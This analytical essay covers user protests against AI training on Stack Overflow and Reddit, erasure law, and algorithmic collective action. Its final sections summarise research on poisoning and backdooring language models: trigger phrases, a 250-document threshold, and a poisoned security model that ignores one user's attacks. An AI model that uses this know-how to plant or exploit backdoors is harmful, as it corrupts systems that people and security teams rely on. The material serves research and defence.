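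On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow (2024) announced that OpenAI would get access to the site's content through OverflowAPI, which supplies that content to other companies' software. The site then had more than 59 million questions and answers. OpenAI would use the content to improve its models, and ChatGPT would show answers from the site with credit to its community. The deal therefore seemed to cover both training and retrieval, though users complained that nobody would say so plainly. In return, Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models to build its own AI product. The press release did not include a price.

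The company also posted the news on Meta Stack Exchange, the forum where it discusses policy with users of Stack Overflow and its sister sites. There, Stack Overflow (2024) described partnerships as "another revenue stream". Users voted the post down to a score of minus 1,065. One user asked whether the people who wrote the answers would get credit, access to the model or a share of the profit. The next day, another vowed to delete or deface their answers one by one.

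Parmar reported on the security news site BleepingComputer that Stack Overflow would not let a designer named Ben delete his most popular posts, so he replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. Within an hour, moderators had restored the text and suspended his account for seven days. They told him, in a message quoted in The Verge's *Stack Overflow is feeding programmers’ answers to AI*, that posts become "part of the collective efforts" of everyone who contributes and that users should remove them only in extraordinary circumstances.

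Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, was stricter. One of its volunteer moderators, yagmoth555, wrote that staff had asked for 30-day suspensions on a first offence, without warning, because restoring posts takes a long time when many users deface them at once. Another user pointed out on the Meta forum that the network had for years suspended people for mass deletions, whatever their motive.

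In ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. Outsiders cannot check this figure, and no count of the deleted or defaced posts appears to have been published. Some of the protesters were prolific, so the number of people may understate the attempted damage. But if 300 people had each overwritten 100 answers, they would have changed 30,000 posts, or about 0.05% of the site's total. Fan and colleagues removed 8% of a web collection without measurably harming a model's general abilities. A protest of this size could have mattered only for narrow subjects on which the protesters had written most of the answers, and only if moderators had left the changes in place.

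The protest did not stop the deal. The company answered some questions about credit on 14 May, but it had promised credit from the start. The moderators who went on strike in 2023 got more, probably because the site depended on their daily work and could not get it from an archive.

### What contributors had already given away

Contributors to Stack Overflow keep the copyright in their posts, contrary to some news reports that the company owns them. Under the site's terms, they license every post to the company "perpetually and irrevocably" under a Creative Commons licence called BY-SA, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit the author and share any adaptation on the same terms. According to *Stack Exchange*, a wiki page by Archive Team, a group of volunteers who preserve websites, the site moved from version 2.5 of the licence to 3.0 in April 2011 and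 to 4.0 in May 2018. Older posts stay under the version that applied when they were written.

Contributors also grant the company a separate right to exploit their posts commercially, including posts they later remove. Users have argued since 2023 about whether this right lets the company sell posts to an AI developer without requiring credit. Some say the broad commercial wording dates from 2018, in which case it may not cover older posts. The company has told users that it requires credit.

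A chatbot can easily credit an author when it fetches and quotes a page, but credit is much harder to give when a model has learned from millions of posts. Several protesters argued that training on their answers would break the licence for this reason. They may be right, but a breach by OpenAI would give an author a complaint against OpenAI but no right to take the post down.

The site also makes popular posts hard to delete. A person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted, meaning that it solved the problem, and whoever wrote that answer can no longer delete it. People also can't delete their own questions once others have put work into answering them. There is a good reason for this rule, since an answer makes little sense without its question. In *Stack Exchange and digital labor*, Greenhalgh described trying to remove posts and quoted refusals that cited the effort of the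 people who had answered and the needs of future readers. Users can still edit their posts, which is why the protesters turned to defacement, but the site keeps every earlier version, so a moderator can restore the old text.

Even a successful deletion would have come too late for much of the data. Every few months, Stack Exchange, the network to which Stack Overflow belongs, used to publish a full copy of its public posts on the Internet Archive, a free online library. These data dumps preserve posts that later disappear from the site. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) matched 3.55 million answers in the September 2023 dump against the April 2024 dump to identify those that had disappeared in between. The April dump came out before the OpenAI announcement, so anyone who had downloaded it kept its posts even if users deleted or defaced them in May.

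The same method could show how many answers were permanently lost during the protest, but nobody seems to have tried it. No published study measures the effect of either site's protest on a model or a training dataset.

In July 2024, two months after the protest, Stack Overflow stopped uploading its data dumps to the Internet Archive. To download one, users now have to log in and confirm that they will not use it to train a large language model. Archive Team considers this incompatible with the Creative Commons licence. The change makes it harder for AI developers to get the posts without paying, but it doesn't give the users who wrote the posts a say in who may buy them.

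Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) describes the company's data deals as subscriptions under which a partner that loses access must retrain its models without the data. A data striker would want the same thing, including removal from existing models, but only the company can demand it.

### Who loses when an answer disappears

Many Stack Overflow users opposed the deletions, which removed answers that people use to fix their own programs. On the Meta forum, one user said that removing help others rely on was vandalism, and that anyone who disliked the licence should not have posted under it. Another asked protesters to stop because they were making work for other volunteers, who also cared about the site.

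The protesters replied that Stack Overflow had changed the arrangement first. They had written their answers to help other programmers, years before anyone could have expected a chatbot company to buy them in bulk. One argued that if the company could change the arrangement afterward, users could too. Greenhalgh objected that the site appealed to readers' needs without mentioning the money it stood to make from his answers.

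This reply explains why the protesters felt entitled to act, but it does not make the tactic effective. If OpenAI already has a copy of an answer, deleting the post only takes the answer away from human readers, who may then ask ChatGPT instead. Deletion makes more sense when a chatbot fetches posts live, but readers still lose the answer.

Some users stopped posting instead. One asked whether most of Stack Overflow's content already existed or was still to come. The difference matters because the licence covers what contributors have already written but doesn't oblige them to write more.

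### Reddit's new prices

On 18 April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to read the site and post to it. Google and OpenAI had trained language models on Reddit data. Gordon (2023) reported in *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data* that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, did not want to give the value of that data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Huffman told the New York Times that Reddit's conversations were valuable to AI models partly because people post things there that they would otherwise say only in therapy.

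Reddit had concerns besides AI. The same API served independent apps for reading Reddit on phones, and one app developer reported that staff had also mentioned server costs and the money Reddit lost when people avoided its official app. From 1 July, an app that exceeded the free limit would pay $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, the most popular of these apps, had around 900,000 daily users. Its developer, Christian Selig, expected a bill of about $20 million a year, or roughly $22 per daily user, and announced that Apollo would close. Huffman disputed the estimate.

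The protest was mainly about the apps. An open letter of 1 June asked for prices that would let the apps survive, and more than 6,800 users signed it, according to Know Your Meme. The next day, a user founded the forum r/Save3rdPartyApps and proposed a two-day blackout. Volunteer moderators, many of whom relied on the apps for their work, would set their communities to private so that outsiders could not read them.

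Reddit's stated reason for the new prices was AI training, while the protesters wanted to keep their apps. Some of them surely disliked AI training too, but nobody appears to have surveyed them about it. Their main demand, cheaper access to the API, would not have kept posts away from AI companies. The protest is good evidence about whether users can pressure a platform and control what they have posted there, but weak evidence about pressure on AI companies.

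### The blackout and the overwritten comments

Nearly 9,000 of Reddit's more than 100,000 active communities went dark in the week of 12 June, and the protest briefly crashed the site. Huffman told staff in a leaked memo that the episode would pass, and Morris (2023), in *Reddit’s CEO just infuriated his striking moderators*, reported that this made moderators more determined. In public, Huffman said that Reddit was "not negotiating" on its decision, according to Grantham-Philips (2023) in *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums*.

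More than 4,000 communities were still closed at the end of that week, and more than 2,600 were still closed when The Verge reported on the pressure to reopen in *Reddit blackout protest pressure mods change rules*. Reddit told the moderators of r/harrypotter that staying closed was not an option, although its members had voted to do so. The company replaced moderators of large communities who refused to reopen them. The independent apps lost access on 1 July.

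The protesters got very little. Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities from the fees and promised that moderation tools would keep free access. It also agreed to restore moderators' access to a data-archiving tool, which an organiser quoted in Platformer's *Reddit doubles down* called a microscopic concession.

Some Reddit users ran scripts that replaced their old comments with other text and then deleted them. Several complained that the originals came back. One posted screenshots of a profile that was empty on 14 June and full again two days later. Reddit denied restoring the comments, according to a note in the Birdwatch Archive (2023), which collects corrections that Twitter users wrote on one another's posts.

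The complaints have a plausible innocent explanation. Scripts could not reach comments in communities that had gone private during the blackout, so those comments survived and reappeared when the communities reopened. Profile pages also list only a user's more recent comments, so an account can look empty when it isn't. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the complaints this explains, and, as with Stack Overflow, there seems to be no count of how many comments users removed.

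Archives had also copied a great deal of Reddit by then. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes monthly downloads that together contained 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019. Reagle, in *On TheoryOfReddit*, notes that people used Pushshift to find messages their authors had deleted, and that it had trouble keeping up with removal requests, which was one of the reasons given for cutting off its API access. The overwriting would not have affected a developer who had an old copy of Pushshift.

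### How many people left Reddit

The best measurement concerns users who left. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had relied on the independent apps. Reddit doesn't reveal which app somebody uses, so the researchers tracked comments from January to November 2023 by the 9,125 people who had posted in forums about six of the apps.

An average of 3,263 of these people were active each day from February to May, compared with 2,548 from August to November, a fall of 22%. The group's total number of comments fell by only 16%, so those who stayed must have been the more active commenters on average. On 30 June, 331 people in the group made their last comment, compared with about six on a normal day. About 45% of those who had publicly threatened to leave did so.

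The spike on 30 June is strong evidence that the shutdown drove people away, though the 22% probably includes some who would have left anyway. The figures also leave out people who read Reddit without commenting. Waltenberger and colleagues found no effect on overall activity in the ten large communities that app users visited most.

A fifth of a committed group left, but Reddit as a whole continued as before. People in that group could read the same discussions by installing the official app, which was much easier than moving to a less active site. The lack of an alternative was also the most common obstacle to protest in the 2019 survey by Li and colleagues.

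### The licensing deals

Reddit later licensed its data to Google and OpenAI. In the filing for its 2024 stock market listing, the company reported that the licensing contracts it had signed by then were worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Reddit had 73 million daily users at the time of the protest, so the contracts were worth about $0.90 to $1.40 per daily user per year. The money helped the company list its shares that March, when investors valued it at close to $9 billion.

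Stack Overflow had announced in 2023 that it too would charge AI developers. It reached a deal with Google in early 2024, a few months before its deal with OpenAI. There are no reliable public figures for either deal.

A union of Reddit users might win each member only about a dollar a year from these deals, though it could ask for other things, such as a veto over particular buyers. A bigger problem is that Reddit could sign the deals without its users' agreement. By ending free access to the API, Reddit had gained leverage over AI companies from data its users had written. The users had none of that leverage unless they could credibly threaten to stop writing, and after June 2023 Reddit had good reason to think that most would keep writing.

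### What a legal right to erasure can do

Vincent and colleagues expected people who strike by deleting old data to rely on laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Both laws give people a right to have a company delete personal data about them, with some exceptions, whether or not its website offers a delete button. The Server Fault moderator who was suspending protesters pointed them to the company's legal request form as a better way to object.

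Under the GDPR, personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a name, an email address or an account history. An explanation of how to sort a list in Python usually isn't personal data once nobody can connect it to its author. When somebody deletes a Stack Overflow account, the company removes the name and keeps the posts. A user on the Meta forum thought that this was all the GDPR required, while another replied that removing names is hard to reconcile with a licence that requires credit to authors.

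Reddit is a harder case, because people there write about their illnesses, families and jobs, and a comment can identify its author even without a username. Huffman advertised this confessional quality to AI companies, and it also brings comments under European data protection law. California's law is narrower, at least as interpreted in the Birdwatch note, because it covers personal information but not public postings.

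A copyright licence is separate from a data protection right, and European users do not sign away their right to erasure by accepting a website's terms. Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* was therefore too quick to treat Stack Overflow's terms as an answer to protesters who invoked that right. But the right has exceptions, such as for freedom of expression and some archives, and for most programming answers it would probably only remove a name.

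When a company must erase personal data it has published, the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the erasure request. It does not have to get their copies back, and it cannot notify people it doesn't know about. A Reddit user who wanted their data removed from every archive and training set would have to find out who held a copy and write to each of them.

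Erasure also does not change models already trained. A regulator can order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in a 2021 facial recognition case, but one person's request to delete a few posts is very unlikely to make a developer retrain a large language model.

The law can do more before training starts. In 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts or pay a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) a day. Meta had just paused similar plans in Europe after meeting resistance there.

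### Both sites in 2026

Neither site has given contributors control over AI licensing. The privacy notice in force at Stack Overflow (2026) in January refers users to the terms of use for anything they post publicly, so the permanent licence still governs old answers. Since 2023, Reddit has required AI developers to get the company's permission, rather than the contributors', before training on its data.

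Contributors still decide whether to write anything new, and many on Stack Overflow have stopped. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting had fallen by about 25% relative to similar sites that the chatbot affected less. Most of these people presumably stopped because they had found a quicker way to get answers, not as a protest.

The questions still being asked on Stack Overflow are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 of the site's questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from roughly 13% to 58%. People who can answer advanced questions are harder to replace than people who answer basic ones, so a strike by them might now do more damage per person than the 2024 protest could have.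 They would have to withhold new answers, since they cannot withdraw their old ones.

*AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) cites research that found contributors to DeviantArt, a site where artists publish their work, posted 22% less after the site introduced an AI image generator. The artists may have been objecting to the generator, or they may have expected less attention for their own pictures.

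Some Reddit users have turned from deleting data to corrupting it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities that support, oppose or debate AI and identified 3,312 actions against AI. Most targeted AI companies' crawlers or training data, for example by altering images so that models learn the wrong thing from them. Reddit also hosts r/PoisonAI, a forum whose members make up claims for AI systems to repeat. Because these users are adding new data, neither the licence nor archived copies of old posts hinder them.

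## How large a group must be to steer a model by changing its data

The claims that members of r/PoisonAI invent are a tiny part of the text that AI developers collect, and so were the posts that protesters removed from Stack Overflow. Removing so little text hardly affects a model, but adding altered data can affect it a great deal if participants agree on what to change. A theory called algorithmic collective action estimates how many participants are needed.

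*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory for a company that trains a classifier, a model that gives each example one of several labels. A share of the users, the collective, alters its data by a common rule, and the company trains on this data mixed with everyone else's unaltered data. For example, freelancers on a job site might all put an unusual character, the planted signal, into their resumes so that the site's model learns to tag any resume containing it as a software developer's. The collective's success is the share of all users who would get the tag if they added the character to their resumes.

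In technical terms, a planted signal is a backdoor. Hardt and colleagues do not regard the collective as an attacker, because its members pursue their own interests with their own data. They acknowledge, however, that security researchers study much the same technique.

### Why a rare signal needs few people

Suppose the classifier is perfect, meaning that it gives every possible resume the label that most often accompanied it in the training data. The collective's resumes all pair the unusual character with the label "software developer". The only competing labels come from ordinary resumes that happen to contain the character and are labeled differently.

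Suppose a site has a million users, and one ordinary resume in 10,000 contains the character, or about 100 in all. If 1,000 people join the collective, those 100 resumes can cancel the effect of at most 100 of the collective's. At least 90% of the collective's resumes therefore get the tag its members want. If the members are typical users, the same would be true of everyone else's resumes if the character were added to them. The other 998,900 users don't affect the result, because their resumes don't contain the character and so the model can't learn from them which tag goes with it.

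The general formula needs four quantities:

- α is the collective's share of all users.
- ξ is the signal's rarity, the share of ordinary data that already contains it. A smaller number means a rarer signal.
- Δ is the strength of competing labels. If 70% of the ordinary resumes with the character carry some rival label and 20% carry the target label, the rival leads by 0.5. Δ is the largest such lead for any version of the signal.
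- ε measures how far the classifier is from perfect, with 0 for a perfect one.

Hardt and colleagues corrected their lower bound on the collective's success, S, in August 2024. The corrected version is:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

The fraction (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary users per member of the collective. Multiplying it by ξ gives the number of ordinary examples per member that contain the signal, and multiplying that by Δ gives the rival label's lead among those examples. The table applies the formula to a signal with a rarity of 0.0001 and a perfect classifier.

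| Collective's share | Members per million users | Guaranteed success, Δ = 1 | Guaranteed success, Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.01% | 50.0% |

When competing labels are as strong as possible, the collective is guaranteed some success only if it outnumbers the ordinary users whose data contains the signal. Without that guarantee, it might still succeed, because the formula gives only a minimum. If the signal were ten times rarer, a collective about a tenth of the size would get the same guarantee.

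If the signal never occurs in ordinary data, ξ is zero and the formula guarantees complete success to a collective of any size, even one person. The formula assumes a perfect classifier with unlimited data, but a real model has to see a pattern several times to learn it.

### Fixed labels and erased signals

Users often control their text but not its label. A freelancer writes the resume, while the site may decide on the tag. Members can still insert the character only in resumes that already have the target label, but this takes more people. The bound becomes:

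S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p)/(pα)] × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

Here p is the probability that a resume has the target label in ordinary data, taken for the resume where that probability is lowest. If p is 0.1 and the rarity is again 0.0001, a collective of 1% is guaranteed 91% success, while a collective of 0.1% is guaranteed only 10%. Guaranteeing 90% success takes about nine times as many people as when members can change their labels.

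Some collectives want a model to stop using information it already uses, such as the length of a video or a person's sex. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal. Members leave the information in their data but choose the label that would be most likely if nobody could see it. To work out that label they need statistics about other users, which they can estimate by pooling their own data. The bound is:

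S(α) ≥ 1 − [2(1 − α)/α] × τ − ε/(1 − ε)

The quantity τ is the average amount by which the information changes the label probabilities. If τ is one percentage point, a 90% guarantee requires about 17% of all users. If τ is five points, it requires half of all users.

Erasing a signal usually takes far more people because every ordinary user's data contains the association the collective wants the model to stop learning. A few people are enough if the signal barely affects the labels, but then they have little to complain about. Someone who objects that a hiring model discriminates against women wants a signal erased, so in theory some of the most serious complaints are the hardest to address by changing the data.

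### A hundred altered resumes

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 resumes from a gig-work site. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of the resumes to tag each one with up to ten IT skills, and repeated this more than 2,000 times with different collectives and settings. Members of each collective inserted after every 20 words a small dash that no other resume contained, and changed their resume's label to the target skill. The researchers then inserted the dash in all the test resumes and counted how often the model predicted that skill.

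The collective could consistently control the prediction by changing well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 resumes. When members couldn't change labels, they had to mark about 10% of the resumes that already had the target label. This came to about 1% of the training data for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. Even then, the model reliably included the target among its predicted skills but did not reliably rank it first.

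The theory predicts that weak competition helps the collective, and success without label changes did rise sharply when the researchers gave some resumes random labels. Success fell when they trained the model for less time, so training a model thoroughly makes it easier to steer. Placing the dash after every 10 words or every 50 made little difference, presumably because either spacing was equally rare in ordinary resumes.

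Because the dash was unique, the formula would have guaranteed success to a single freelancer if the classifier had been perfect. In practice, success took up to about a hundred freelancers. The experiment doesn't show how this number changes with the size of the dataset. A site with ten million resumes might also need about a hundred altered ones, or it might need 0.5% of the total, which is 50,000.

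### One song in many playlists

Steering also works on recommender systems, where users have no labels to change. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song by a little-known artist. They used a public version of a recommender that Deezer had deployed to all its users. It learns which songs tend to follow one another and suggests additions to a playlist. They trained it on 980,000 playlists by Spotify users in the United States. In each simulated campaign, the owners of 10 to 20,000 playlists added the same song once and changed nothing else.

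The effect depended almost entirely on where the collective placed the song. Placing it at the same early position in every playlist did practically nothing. Small collectives did best by placing it directly after the least popular song in each playlist. That unpopular song serves the same purpose as the rare character in a resume. Few other playlists contain it, so there is little competing evidence about what should follow it, and a single insertion may be enough.

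A collective with 0.025% of the playlists got its song recommended for up to about 0.6% of test playlists, 25 times the collective's own share. An average song that occurred equally often in the training data got about a fortieth as many recommendations. A collective with 2% of the playlists, using a method better suited to large groups, got the song recommended for roughly a fifth of playlists, about 10 times the group's share.

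Fans would have to know which songs are unpopular across the whole service. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated songs' popularity from play counts that Spotify displayed in 2024, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. With these estimates, a collective of 1% achieved more than 85% of the effect it had with exact figures, and a collective of 0.1% achieved about half.

The campaign barely affected other users. Even when the collective controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the new song displaced a relevant one fewer than 15% of the times it appeared. Members' own recommendations stayed as good as before, and the displaced songs came from artists at all levels of popularity.

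The service loses almost nothing when fans use this method, which makes it attractive to them but also means they can't use it as a threat. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that famous artists, or individuals who control many playlists, could use it too. An artist with ten times as many fans as a newcomer could recruit a larger collective and cancel out the newcomer's gains.

### What a collective can know in advance

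Only the company has all the data, so a collective can't directly measure how rare its signal is or how strong the competing labels are. But members may want to know whether a plan will work before they risk their accounts on it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) showed in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that members can pool their unaltered data to estimate these quantities, then subtract a margin for sampling error to get a minimum success rate that holds with whatever probability they choose.

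Another experiment used an invented site with a million records of cars, each rated excellent, good, average or poor. The collective wanted a certain kind of SUV to be rated poor. It needed about 10% of the records to be confident of substantial influence, although just under 5% was enough in practice. Both figures are much higher than in the resume experiment, because ordinary users had also submitted records of these SUVs and mostly rated them excellent.

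A collective that wanted only to stop the SUVs being rated excellent needed about 3%, because it could push each one towards whichever rating was already in second place. Removing an established label can therefore be easier than planting a particular new one on the same examples. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that the advantage of planting is that a collective can choose a signal hardly anyone else uses. That option isn't available to people who object to how a model treats existing cars, posts or job applicants.

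Gauthier and colleagues also found that a group making up the same percentage of users gets a better guarantee on a larger site, because it has more members and therefore more data, which makes its estimates more accurate. They infer that large platforms may be more vulnerable. But 5% of a larger platform is also more people to recruit.

Gauthier and colleagues' bound is stricter than the 2024 bound for imperfect classifiers. Hardt and colleagues subtract ε/(1 − ε) once, from the overall success rate. Gauthier and colleagues subtract it from the collective's lead over competing labels for each version of the signal, so a collective that supplies 0.1% of the data has no guarantee of success unless ε is below about 0.1%. The stricter bound seems right, because a classifier that fits 99% of the data perfectly could still be wrong on the 0.1% that the collective supplied. But this is a worst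 case, and very small collectives did succeed against the imperfect model in the resume experiment.

The calculation assumes that members are typical users, but they often aren't. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who campaign against SUVs probably have little data about SUVs. Battiloro and colleagues show that a collective can allow for such differences, though its guarantee weakens as the differences grow.

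### Members who make mistakes and collectives that clash

Real members misread instructions, so in *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the resume experiment with collectives in which up to half the members made mistakes. Some inserted the wrong character, and others put the right one in arbitrary places. In some tests, the mistaken members also gave their resumes a random label.

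When members got both the character and the label wrong, the success of a 0.5% collective fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. When they got only the text wrong, success fell only slightly. Using the wrong character reduced success more than putting it in the wrong position.

A collective that contributed 0.25% of the training resumes, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than one that contributed 0.5%, with 40% making mistakes. Of the 20,000 training resumes, the smaller collective had about 45 correct and 5 mistaken, while the larger had 60 correct and 40 mistaken. Since the larger collective did worse despite having more correct resumes, its mistaken ones must have done harm. The model probably treated the different characters as similar and learned conflicting labels for them.

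Organisers may therefore gain more from instructing 50 people carefully than from recruiting another 50. Infiltrators could also make the same mistakes on purpose, and a campaign that recruits in public can hardly keep them out.

Separate collectives can obstruct one another in the same way. Karan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two collectives did much worse because they used different characters and wanted different labels. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, a forerunner of their 2026 paper, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) calculated how much such conflicts weaken a collective's guarantee. For a perfect classifier, the guarantee falls by the overlap between the signals multiplied by the ratio of opposing members to the collective's own. If two equally large collectives use the same signal for different labels, both lose their guarantees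 completely. If only 10% of one collective's data contains the other's signal, the other's guarantee falls by 10 percentage points.

In the 2025 formula, another collective with the same target neither helps nor hurts. The 2026 version counts the help. Collectives that plant the same signal with the same label act as one large collective. If they use unrelated signals, each has only its own members, so when a movement splits into four equal parts, each part has a quarter of the movement's strength. In a simulation, four collectives together supplied 40% of 500,000 records. Their average guaranteed success was 97% when they were of similar size and wanted the same label, and close to zero when they wanted different labels.

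Battiloro and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on synthetic records and US census data, with two collectives that held 30% of the data between them. The collectives did at least as well as their guarantees in 118 of 120 comparisons, but in 17 of the 60 settings the guarantee was zero or lower, so any result would have met it. AI companies have also faced nothing like a collective with 30% or 40% of the data.

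### From steering a model to pressing a company

The collectives in these studies mostly get what they want directly from the model. The freelancers get their tag and the fans get their recommendations whether or not the company agrees or notices. A collective that wants a company to pay its contributors or cancel a contract has to give the company a reason to act, and a hidden character that affects only the resumes containing it gives little reason. The simulated data strikes damaged a recommender for everyone, but they took about 30% of users. The fraction of a percent in the resume experiment was enough to steer a model, which is easier than damaging it for everyone.

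Hardt and colleagues do have a result that bears on general damage. Each training example pushes a model's weights towards values that fit that example better. To make the company end up with a particular model, the collective has to cancel the push that everyone else's data exerts against it. For simple models whose training has a single best solution, the share of users this takes is at most:

ordinary push / (ordinary push + collective's push)

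The size a collective needs depends on how hard its members' data pushes the model compared with ordinary users' data, with both averaged per person and measured at the model that the collective wants. If members can push only as hard as ordinary users, they may need to be half of the population, but if they can push nine times as hard, 10% is enough. Ordinary data pushes hard against a model that does badly at everything, so causing general damage takes a larger group than changing the model slightly. For more complex models such as neural networks, the theory requires the collective to see the model at every training step and adjust its data each time, which users of a commercial AI product cannot do.

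A company can also limit how much any one training example affects the model. Differential privacy, a training method meant to protect individuals' data, does this and adds random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action against models trained with differential privacy, and Battiloro and colleagues cite research showing that such training can make collectives less successful.

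All these bounds assume that the company trains on whatever it receives. A character that appears in no other resume is powerful because it is unique, but the company could also find it with a simple count of unusual characters. An altered playlist is harder to spot because it is a normal playlist with one more song. Organisers have to give members instructions for either tactic, and if those instructions are public, the company can read them and remove every example that follows them.

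A low threshold also does not ensure that anyone will join. Hardt and colleagues adapt the economist Mancur Olson's argument about free riders, people who benefit from a group's work without contributing. Suppose that members lose c by joining and gain S, the collective's level of success, while outsiders gain a fraction γ of S. Joining is worthwhile only if S is greater than c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and outsiders gain half as much as members, the collective must already be more than 40% successful before anyone has a selfish reason to join. If outsiders gain 90% as much, even complete success is not enough. A concession such as a new privacy policy benefits every user equally, so a protest seeking one has to rely on people who join for other reasons.

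Extending these results from classifiers to chatbots is the least certain step. The resume experiment used a language model, but that model only chose among ten labels, whereas a chatbot writes text and is trained on an enormous amount of it. Fan and colleagues trained one of their models on 1.6 trillion tokens from web pages. To supply 0.1% of that, a collective would have to write 1.6 billion tokens, or about eight million forum comments of 200 tokens each. No user protest has produced nearly that much text, but poisoning experiments on language models suggest that the number of altered documents matters more than their share of the training data.

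## Poisoned documents in training data

Campaigners who poison a language model may be trying to make it worse at everything, to teach it one false claim, or to plant a backdoor. These aims require very different amounts of text. The best-known result is that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, but some protest writers cite it as proof that a small group could ruin a model altogether.

### What each aim demands of the poisoner

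To make a model worse in general, poisoned documents must make up a noticeable share of its training data, so a poisoner has to supply more of them as datasets grow. If a dataset contains millions of working programs, a few hundred faulty ones hardly change what the model learns about programming.

A false claim in training data competes only with other text on the same subject. Getting a model to say that Paris is in Spain would take an enormous number of documents, but a claim about an invented village would take far fewer because no other text contradicts it. To reach users, the claim must also persist through the later training that turns the model into an assistant, and it must appear in answers when people ask about the subject in their own words.

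A backdoor faces the least competition from ordinary text, because the poisoner can choose a trigger that almost never occurs there, like the unusual character in the freelancers' resumes. But the backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears in the model's input. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, contrasts attacks that lower overall performance with backdoors, which leave accuracy on clean inputs intact. Backdoors therefore suit a spy or a criminal better than a protester, who gains little from damage that customers never see.

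A false claim in training data can also act as a backdoor. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two small models to sort security alerts into malicious and harmless. They trained the models on 1,000 ordinary alerts and 100 malicious ones from a user called Alice that were falsely labelled harmless. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test, while classifying 82.7% of ordinary alerts correctly. A buyer who knew only that the original models had scored about 18% would have seen a large improvement. However, the models scored 96% and 86% when trained without the poison, so a company that also trained a clean version would have had a reason to investigate.

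### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

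The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They trained the rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To check for the backdoor, they measured perplexity with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 meant visibly broken text.

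Models of every size acquired the backdoor when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data this was.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in every |
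|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% | 14,000 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The share of poisoned documents was 43 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest, but the backdoor still worked. It also tended to appear at a similar point in each run, after the model had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

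Hardt and colleagues' formula suggests why. If ordinary documents never contain the trigger, adding more of them does not weaken what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues add that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution.

The researchers found the same pattern with a less crude behaviour. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

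Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German when a trigger was present. Making the trigger work more than 80% of the time took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

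Protesters can rarely add documents to a company's fine-tuning data, though they may be able to submit false ratings. They can reach pretraining data more easily, since anyone can publish a web page.

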